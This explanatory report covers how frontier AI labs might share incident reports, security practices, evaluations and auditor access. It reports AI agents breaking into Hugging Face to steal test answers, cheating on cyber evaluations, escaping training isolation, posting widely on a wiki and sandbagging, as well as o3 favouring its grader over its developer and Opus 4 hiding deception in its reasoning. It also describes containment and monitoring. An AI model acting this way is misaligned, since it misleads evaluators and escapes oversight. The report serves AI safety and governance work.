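- NASA sends out alerts and a regular newsletter, so people can see that reports lead somewhere.

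Like NASA, the Frontier Model Forum receives sensitive information but cannot punish anyone. It also promises confidentiality, but it cannot protect firms from regulators, which only a government can do. The firms that send it information also fund it and sit on its board.

Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas the Forum has six members. A report that a model with certain abilities escaped from a certain kind of test could easily reveal which lab built the model. A pilot also gains personal protection by admitting a mistake, while an engineer who tells a rival about an accident may only create trouble for their employer.

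In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would bring AI closer to the aviation model. The alliance is led by Nvidia, an AI chipmaker that is not a Forum member. According to Muncaster, the exchange would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, focus on learning instead of blame, and be governed independently so that no single company could control its findings. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part. A break-in makes headlines, but when an agent tests a boundary and fails, people outside the company normally don't hear about it, even though others running similar systems need to. The alliance has published only a draft, so nobody yet knows whether the leading labs would report anything they could keep to themselves.

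### Will labs share embarrassing facts?

Critics can object that labs will share only what makes them look vigilant. A lab that warns others about distillation looks like a victim, but one that reports its own accident looks careless and at fault. Editing the accident report does not help much, because the most damaging part is the accident itself.

OpenAI's conduct in another case supports the objection. In September 2026 outside researchers revealed that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were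 investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

Labs do sometimes share facts that hurt them, and Anthropic's conduct in July is the best evidence. It told organisations about intrusions they had not detected, then told the public, although it could probably have kept quiet for longer. OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents' behaviour and publish what they found in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The outsiders were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research.

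The order of events makes this reply less reassuring, though. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed first. OpenAI spoke up after Hugging Face had published and the two companies had matched their evidence, and Anthropic followed OpenAI. Each disclosure made the next easier, because a company attracts less blame for admitting to a problem its rival has just admitted to. A lab that discovers a new kind of failure has the most to teach the others, but no rival's earlier admission to reduce the blame.

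Law could give labs more reason to report incidents, but the present rules leave large gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, points out that California officials judged that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses, including those during training and internal tests, and to make sure that lessons reach other developers. The standards body that the largest labs are planning may also set reporting rules.

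The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because broad legal duties would swamp the authorities with reports and discourage firms from sharing early signs. Aviation gives some support to both sides. Pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary, as the Forum would prefer, but they depend on legal protection that only a government can give. GovAI also proposes trials of such protection for labs that report early and candidly.

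Either approach depends on a lab's staff recognising a near miss. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert and let the test continue, so a duty to report would probably have changed nothing that day. It might have mattered after 5 July, when responders had found a serious compromise and the company still restarted its cyber tests within two days.

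## Can rivals share security practices without weakening their own defences?

Security practices are the rules and equipment a lab relies on every day, so they stay useful longer than a warning about one attack, which loses its value once every lab has blocked that attack. They protect the weights, the training recipe, the training data (which an attacker could tamper with to plant hidden behaviour) and the internal systems where staff write code and talk to one another.

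A lab can lock a model's weights inside a few data centres, but it can't lock up the recipe for training the model in the same way, because part of it is in people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain this kind of knowledge, and notes that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Possible thieves include criminals, foreign intelligence services and a lab's own employees. Since the summer of 2026, labs have also had to guard against their own models.

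### Five levels of security

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. They also defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
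| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The scale gave labs a common vocabulary, and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is a joint effort to reach the scale's top level. It brings together about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs, government experts and data-centre companies. The task force published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but this does not mean that either person endorses the whole draft.

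The draft is meant to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and up to $1 billion. It would cut the lab's most sensitive network off from all outside networks. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves inside that network, where only approved and digitally signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would make theft slow even if every other defence failed.

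Limiting how fast data can leave the enclave gives staff far more time to notice a theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need almost four months if the enclave could send out only 100 kilobytes per second. Researchers inside the lab can still get useful answers from the model because text needs little bandwidth.

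The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. That target implies that labs are still some way short of SL5 in 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how far short, and a lab has good reason to keep its rating private, because a low one would attract thieves.

### Where the line falls

The draft standard is public, so potential thieves can read it too, but many security rules still work when a thief knows them. If two people must approve any copying of the weights, a thief who knows the rule still has to corrupt or deceive both of them. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same principle to military ciphers in 1883, arguing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

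Other details protect a lab only while they are secret. Suppose a lab's monitoring software raises an alarm when an account downloads more than five gigabytes in a day. A thief who learns this limit will stay below it. Sharing live settings like this is therefore a large risk, and it helps a rival very little because the rival's network and normal traffic are different. The table gives examples of what labs can share and what they should keep secret.

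| Subject | What labs can pool | What each lab should keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A shared description of their resources and methods | Which of its own weaknesses they could use today |
| Networks | The principle of isolating the weights and limiting outgoing data | Live configurations, addresses and temporary exceptions |
| Monitoring | Kinds of behaviour worth watching for | The exact rules that trigger an alarm |
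| Staff | Standards for vetting, and rules on joint approval | Who is under investigation, and why |
| Suppliers | Features that chips and cloud services need | Which of its machines still lack them |
| Exercises | How the testers got in, once the lab has fixed the hole | Holes that remain open |

Labs may have the most to gain from acting together when they deal with suppliers. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. This is a demanding form of confidential computing, which hides data from the owner of the machine. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement because they rely on the host computer's main processor to help isolate memory and check code. Commercial chip makers also generally leave physical attacks out of their security plans.

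Designing new protection into a chip takes years, so a lab that waits until after a theft to ask for it will be too late. If several labs publish the same requirements, a chip maker can build one product for all of them, and has more reason to listen than it might if only one customer asked. The labs reveal almost nothing about their current defences by asking, because the request describes a chip that doesn't exist yet.

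Labs could also share the cost of developing protective hardware. Some of this work is already happening outside the labs, such as Intelligence Security Lab's development of highly secure computing clusters, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*. But if every lab buys the same device, one hidden flaw could expose them all. The draft standard addresses a version of this problem by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Labs that develop hardware together would need similar variety.

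Staff vetting is harder to standardise. Government agencies can use official records and legal powers to vet their staff, while companies rely mostly on interviews and references. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. A common vetting standard would help, but companies would still lack the state's legal powers.

### Does a lab gain from its rivals' security?

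The weakest-link argument for pooling security is that a thief needs only one frontier model, so if several labs have models of similar ability, a sensible thief will target the lab with the weakest defences.

In a hypothetical group of five labs, a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of the first four and a 20% chance at the fifth. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 26.2%. If one of the strong labs halved its own risk to 1%, the total would fall only to 25.5%. Halving the risk at the weak lab would cut it to 17%. The strong lab would therefore protect the public much better by helping its rival than by improving its own defences, and the difference grows if a thief who fails at one lab moves on to the next.

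But these figures measure the danger to the public, and a lab also cares about its competitive position. When a rival suffers a break-in, that rival may lose customers and months of engineering time. A lab behind the leader might even benefit if the leader's training recipe leaked publicly.

Whether helping a rival with security is worthwhile for a lab depends on what a thief would take from the rival. Suppose that by helping, the lab loses 1, in arbitrary units, and lowers the chance of a break-in at the rival by ten percentage points.

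- If the target is the rival's weights, a theft might cost the helper 40, through attacks with the stolen model, a new competitor or harsh rules for the whole industry. It might also bring the helper 10 in new customers. Helping is then worth 0.1 × (40 − 10) − 1 = 2, so the lab should help.
- If the target is the rival's personnel records, a break-in might cost the helper only 2 and still bring in 10. Helping is then worth 0.1 × (2 − 10) − 1 = −1.8, so the lab has no selfish reason to help.

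With these figures, helping is worthwhile only if the harm to the helper exceeds its commercial gain by at least 10. The weakest-link argument is therefore strong for theft of the most capable models but weak for ordinary corporate break-ins. The SL5 effort fits this pattern, since labs have contributed to a standard against the worst thefts.

Complying with SL5, however, demands much more of a lab than contributing to the draft. Secure buildings are expensive, and their isolation can slow research. The draft also requires large transfers between sites to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impractical to train one model across several locations. A lab that accepts such limits alone could fall behind rivals that do not. The task force gives labs the option of SL5 but doesn't oblige them to adopt it, so it can't solve this problem by itself.

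OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A legal minimum would put the same burden on every lab it covered. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) reports that the agents used weaknesses in other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

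Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral never reached the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were and about how Cathedral conducted the test, which was part of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing.

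The weights stayed safe, which matters most, but meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models can contain parts of a training recipe. A lab that protects only its weights could still lose valuable know-how through its sales software.

Other labs can easily apply the general lesson because nearly every large company uses such software. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. Without knowing how Anthropic's network is laid out, other labs can list the outside products that touch their systems, remove permissions those products don't need, and keep sensitive research discussions away from them.

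Rivals would benefit even more from knowing which products were vulnerable, but neither company has named them publicly. Withholding the names makes sense until the flaws are fixed, because naming a product would also tell attackers where to look. If the finder tells the software maker first, as is usual, one fix protects all the maker's customers, including Anthropic's rivals, even if Anthropic has no wish to help them. This route therefore avoids the problem that companies have little incentive to share news of ordinary break-ins.

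### The recording device at OpenAI

In the second case, federal prosecutors charged one of OpenAI's own engineers in October 2026 with secretly placing a recording device in a conference room, apparently to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

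According to the complaint, someone had plugged the device into the back of a television. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere showed the engineer near the room about six times in September without permission to use it. The engineer had also used an office tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. After the discovery on 30 September, OpenAI added a camera to the room, which the FBI says recorded the engineer returning to check behind the television.

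Other labs can use most of this, whatever a court decides about the engineer. They can inspect the equipment in rooms where staff discuss secrets, put cameras at the entrances, and ask why someone is looking up rooms they have no reason to visit. Securing the weights would not have protected against a microphone, which fits RAND's point that a recipe can leak through conversation.

But if OpenAI had told its rivals in the days between the discovery and the arrest, the suspect could have found out and might have stayed away from the new camera. A wider warning could also have damaged an innocent person's reputation. Labs should therefore tell only the people who need to act on a live investigation, and share the method once the investigation no longer depends on secrecy.

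### What OpenAI published about containment

OpenAI has shown how a lab can describe a defence in outline. In October 2026 it announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). On 18 November it explained the wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company does not yet trust training to keep a model from doing harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on containment and monitoring.

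A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three layers of containment at OpenAI. A sandbox, or restricted workspace, limits what the model may do. Virtual machines separate each job from the computer it runs on. An outer barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that the company can find gaps before another model uses them. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

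OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all the company's research jobs that run models, and output also stops if the system itself fails. The stop works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to add one to their own program. Any lab could adopt that principle, although its engineers would have to build their own version.

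OpenAI's account of a lapse in September is as useful as the design. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. A rival can learn from these times that a fast stop is not enough. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene, and in September most of the delay came while people were dealing with the alert.

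OpenAI has published other practices at a similar level of detail. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, offers early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a training run. Rivals can use the guidelines without seeing the evidence for any particular model.

Publishing security practices carries an unusual risk here, because future models will probably train on public text that describes how labs contain them. That is a reason to leave out the exact monitoring rules and any unrepaired gaps, but a weaker reason to hide the general design. Containment that works only if the model doesn't know about it would be a poor defence against a model that can explore its surroundings.

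## Can labs share the tests and facilities used to evaluate models?

Some parts of an evaluation lose value when labs share them, while others improve as more people use them. A test question often stops working once a model has read it, because a correct reply no longer shows that the model could have worked out the answer if it met both question and answer in training. A sound containment system, by contrast, still works on a model that has read about it.

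To test whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, testers need a program that gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to a computer and records what happens. They also need a task that sets the goal and a simulated network to attack. Because a weak attempt could hide a dangerous ability, they use elicitation, which means techniques for drawing the strongest possible performance out of a model. The results range from a single score to a record of every command.

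| Part of the evaluation | What a rival could gain from it | How labs could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Very little, since it works with any model | Openly |
| Questions and tasks | Answers to train on; sometimes specialist knowledge of weapons | Through a custodian that keeps them secret |
| Simulated networks and laboratory studies | Little about any lab's model | As a facility with one operator |
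| Elicitation techniques | Ways to improve its own products | In outline, or through a custodian |
| Results | Where a competitor's model is strong or dangerous | Overall scores; full records only with care |

### The software that runs tests

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use for free. A tester gives Inspect a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Inspect runs the tasks and keeps detailed logs, so another tester can repeat the run or try it on a different model. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

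A rival learns almost nothing from shared evaluation software such as Inspect. The software sends text to a model and receives text back, so it needs no information about how the model works, and it contains no secret test answers unless a tester loads them. Sharing it also means that when one user finds a bug, everyone gets the fix. According to AISI, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect.

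Sharing also saves a lot of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect. AISI also helped Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adopt its sandboxes for testing agents. These users are independent testers and government bodies, so their experience is weaker evidence about what competing labs would do.

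AISI explains in its documentation for *Inspect* that separate packages can add new elicitation and scoring techniques to the program. A lab could therefore run the public program and use it with a private package that contains the lab's best methods.

However, a security flaw in a shared sandbox could let agents escape at every organisation that uses it. Open code at least lets many people look for the flaw, and one repair then protects all of those organisations.

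### Why elicitation is hard to share

Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Bucknall and colleagues point out that some reasoning models now have this instruction built in, so a technique that was valuable for testing has become part of the product.

Elicitation can affect a test result more than the choice of model does. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the program that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing a model without its harness and tools materially understates the risk. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but AISI's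 *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also warns that poor elicitation leads testers to underestimate a model.

Suppose Lab A finds that splitting a job among several copies of its model in a certain way raises the model's success at hacking tasks from 20% to 60%. If A publishes the 60% without the method, Lab B can't repeat the test. B may see its own model score 25% and wrongly conclude that it is much safer than A's. If A describes the method, B can test its model properly, but it can also build the method into a coding product the same week, because splitting up jobs well helps with ordinary programming too. A can't solve this by removing the commercially useful part of the description, because B needs that same part to run the test.

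Giving the model a larger compute budget is one form of elicitation that labs can easily share. Every lab knows that more compute helps, so a lab reveals little by stating how much it used. This information matters because AISI found that raising the usual compute caps changes both the ability testers measure and how fast the frontier appears to move.

For everything else, labs could disclose the kind of method without the details. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for outside evaluations to state which system the testers examined, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Whether labs comply fully will depend on how much detail "methods" requires. Alternatively, each lab could give a custodian a private elicitation package, and the custodian could try every package on every model and report only the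 best score for each model. A lab whose model scored higher than expected would learn that a rival had a better technique, but not what it was.

### How a shared test loses its meaning

Contamination happens when a test leaks into training data, which can occur without anyone cheating. A researcher publishes the questions, other people copy them into forums and code collections, and a lab later gathers those pages with millions of others to train a model.

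The effect on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model can work out a share p of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share m of them. If it always gets the memorised ones right, its score is:

s = m + (1 − m) × p

If a model has memorised the answers to half the questions in a public test and can work out 40% of the rest, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. On new questions of the same difficulty it will score 40%. A tester who has both scores can calculate the memorised share as m = (s − p) / (1 − p), where s is the score on the public test and p is the score on the new questions. Here that is 0.3 / 0.6, or half. A set of secret questions can therefore show how badly a public set has leaked, provided the two sets are equally hard.

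Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, which may cost the lab money but is unlikely to hurt anyone. On a test of safe behaviour, a model that has learned the expected replies looks safer than it is. As far as the accuracy of scores is concerned, labs therefore have more reason to worry about leaks when they share safety tests than when they share virology questions.

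A custodian could guard against contamination by writing the questions, keeping them off the internet, running them on each lab's model and reporting only the totals. It could replace some questions after every round and publish the old ones so outsiders could check whether they were fair. Otherwise, a wrong answer key could go unnoticed for years, because few people can look for mistakes in a secret test.

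Under this arrangement, the lab could still record the questions, because they have to reach the model, which normally runs on the lab's own servers. A contract can forbid this, but the custodian would struggle to tell whether the lab had obeyed it. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private, which would reduce the need for trust.

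Custodians must also protect their questions and answers from the models they test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. That was an extreme case of a common problem. AISI reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If an agent can reach a machine that stores the answer key, its score may reflect its ability to steal the answers instead of the skill being tested.

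### Shared targets and shared blind spots

Labs can optimise for a test even when its contents are secret. If customers and regulators compare labs by one score, each lab will try to raise its own, and the easiest way may be to train on material that resembles the test. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing and note that it can be useful when the test measures safety. For example, a contest to make models harder to jailbreak would benefit the public. But if every jailbreak in the test is in English, labs can get the top score by improving defences only in English.

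Relying on a common suite also means that all the labs miss the same things. Suppose three labs' models share a dangerous ability, and any one suite has a 20% chance of missing it. If the labs all use the same suite, there is a 20% chance that none of them finds it. If they use three suites that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Real suites would do worse because their designers read the same papers and make some of the same assumptions. The gain also depends on the labs telling one another what they find, since otherwise each still has a 20% chance of not knowing about the ability. Labs should therefore share their findings widely but keep some variety in their tests.

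Two assessments of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test suite can matter. The model beat AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it completed. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones on FrontierCyber, a suite of tasks on real software and hardware. The two tests measure different skills, so the results are compatible. A lab that had seen only one of them might have thought that no cyber test could still challenge the model, or that a hardened network was safe from it, depending on which result it saw.

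### The UK's cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges are the best example of an expensive facility that serves several competing labs. One team builds the network, and AISI runs models from different companies on it under similar conditions.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed The Last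 Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

AISI needed a harder range, and spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The range has three domains, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and permissions. Unlike earlier ranges, it contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The model starts on one attacking computer without a login, and has to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain. The testers give it that goal and no other guidance.

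On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the range. The table combines figures from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
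| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models succeeded the first time AISI tried them on the range. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

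Real attackers would face more obstacles. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The testers had also disabled one of Windows's defences because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach the protected systems directly, which gave them a better start than AISI intended. When several labs rely on one range, a mistake like that affects all their results.

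Even so, the results were useful to OpenAI. Its safety policy has a "Critical" level for cyber abilities, which OpenAI says a model can reach by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests closely matching abilities, and AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A shared facility can thus provide evidence for a lab to use in applying its own policy, and that evidence is more credible because the lab didn't build the test.

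However, ranges can go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models then improved even faster. Even at the February rate, that length slightly more than doubles during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy (2 to the power of 5/4.7 is about 2.1), so a range designed for the best model of the day will be out of date by the time it is finished.

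Labs have more reason to share the cost of a range because ranges quickly become too easy. Four labs that each built their own would spend a total of 20 months of a team's work on facilities that might all be too easy by the time they opened. A shared range also stays useful to labs with weaker models after the leading lab's model has beaten it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, so the range still separates weaker models from stronger ones. The institute says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other labs' frontier models. Time and cost can still distinguish models that always succeed. The median cost fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

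The scores are fairly safe to publish, but a full record of a successful run would show attackers how to break into a hardened network. If the record got into training data, it would also make the range a less reliable test. The operator should therefore give the full record only to the lab that made the model and to defenders who need to fix the weaknesses.

The equivalent in biology is a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt a procedure with or without a model's help. These studies are expensive because they need many people, and labs could save money by sharing the group that works without a model. Suppose each of four labs needs 50 volunteers with its model and 50 without. Separate studies would take 400 people, while a joint study with one common comparison group would take 250. However, if this group happens to be unusually skilled, all four models will look less helpful than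 they are.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

AISI's ranges depend on one government's budget and on labs' willingness to submit their models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. It would need substantial money for skilled staff and computing power, which The Straits Times quotes him as saying should "likely mostly come from industry". He based the idea on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms.

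Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Stan relayed that by late September they had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and had considered several well-known people to lead it. The companies appear not to have launched it by early December.

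The reported plan is narrower than Hassabis's proposal in one respect. The authority would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, but reports on the plan don't mention it running tests itself. Setting standards costs much less than a large testing centre and reveals less about each lab, but it doesn't settle who would build another facility like Zero Energy.

CAISI, which already tests models for the US government, is one candidate. In July 2026 it worked with AISI to assess the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A government centre can draw on secret knowledge of weapons that a private body may not have, and it doesn't depend on the labs for funding. OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI that would evaluate frontier systems and support independent assessors. The authority could write general standards while CAISI ran the most sensitive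 tests, but nobody has settled this division of work. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) that the authority had yet to win broad acceptance in the industry or clarify how its work would fit with government regulation.

To meet the White House's 31 December deadline, labs may also have to choose their auditors before there is an authority to certify them.

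### Could the authority keep competitors out?

The reports name only three companies behind the plan. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among them, nor are Nvidia, xAI, Cohere or any Chinese developer. Some of these may join later, but for now three market leaders are designing rules that their competitors might have to follow.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with those labs, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

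The worry is reasonable even if the founders mean well. If certifying a model cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. The founders could also write standards around tests they already run, which a newcomer would have to build from scratch. If customers or governments then insisted on certified models, the newcomer couldn't ignore the authority.

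A certificate might also help small companies. A bank that has never heard of a developer may still trust a respected auditor. Without an accepted standard, the bank may choose a famous lab to be safe. Which effect is larger depends on how the authority works. It could charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish its standards, release free test software, and certify companies that don't join. OpenAI also helped found a more open effort, the Appia Foundation, which will write public specifications that outside assessors can use to check AI systems.

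The labs' plan also lacks the federal oversight that FINRA has. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules, so a small broker can complain to the commission if large brokers write rules that favor themselves. If Cohere had a similar complaint about the labs' body, it would have to appeal to the companies it was accusing or sue them under antitrust law.

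## Can outsiders examine a lab's model without holding its weights?

An auditor can judge only what the lab lets them see, no matter who certifies them. A lab can give outsiders different levels of access to its model, and the weights stay on the lab's own machines at every level except the highest.

### Six levels of access

| Level | What an examiner can learn | What a rival could take away |
|---|---|---|
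| Public interface | How the product behaves with all its safeguards working | Answers to train on, which any customer can get |
| Interface with safeguards off | What the model itself is willing and able to do | Dangerous answers, and a better measure of the model's full ability |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model noticed the test or planned to deceive | Worked reasoning, which teaches a copy more than answers alone |
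| Further training through an interface | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals | Temporary use of an adapted model, and hints about how it responds to training |
| Internal activations | What the model computes on the way to an answer | Clues to the architecture, such as the size of each layer |
| Weights | Anything the examiner has the time and hardware to look for | The model |

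Many safeguards are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. When the public product refuses a request, an examiner can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Testing with the filters off shows whether the model itself refuses. The difference matters most if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, their "chain of thought", before they answer. In a test that OpenAI (2025) described, the instructions implied that its o3 model would lose some of its abilities if it scored high. The model's chain of thought included a plan to get some questions wrong on purpose. An examiner who saw only the answers would have recorded a mediocre score. But OpenAI found Claude Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret, because it often avoided the language of deception even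 when the model was deceiving.

Chains of thought are also good material for distillation, but Apollo Research still wants examiners to have them in bulk. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Apollo would limit how much text could leak by keeping it on machines the developer controls and restricting how fast data can leave them.

Apollo also took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run and trained them further on synthetic documents. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the program grading it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time. An earlier version did so 40% of the time, a difference Apollo would have missed if it had tested only one version.

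Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on an answer, and an examiner can search them for information that doesn't appear in the model's output. A lab that worries about revealing its architecture can run the examiner's program itself and hand back only the result. The examiner then has to trust that the lab ran the program properly.

Outsiders rarely get the weights. In a technical report summarised by MINT Research, Andrew Trask, of the privacy software group OpenMined, and his colleagues write that they know of no lab that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret.

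All six levels concern the model, but the danger also depends on how the company trains the model, who uses it internally and whether anyone monitors it. An examiner can learn a lot about these things without access to the weights.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

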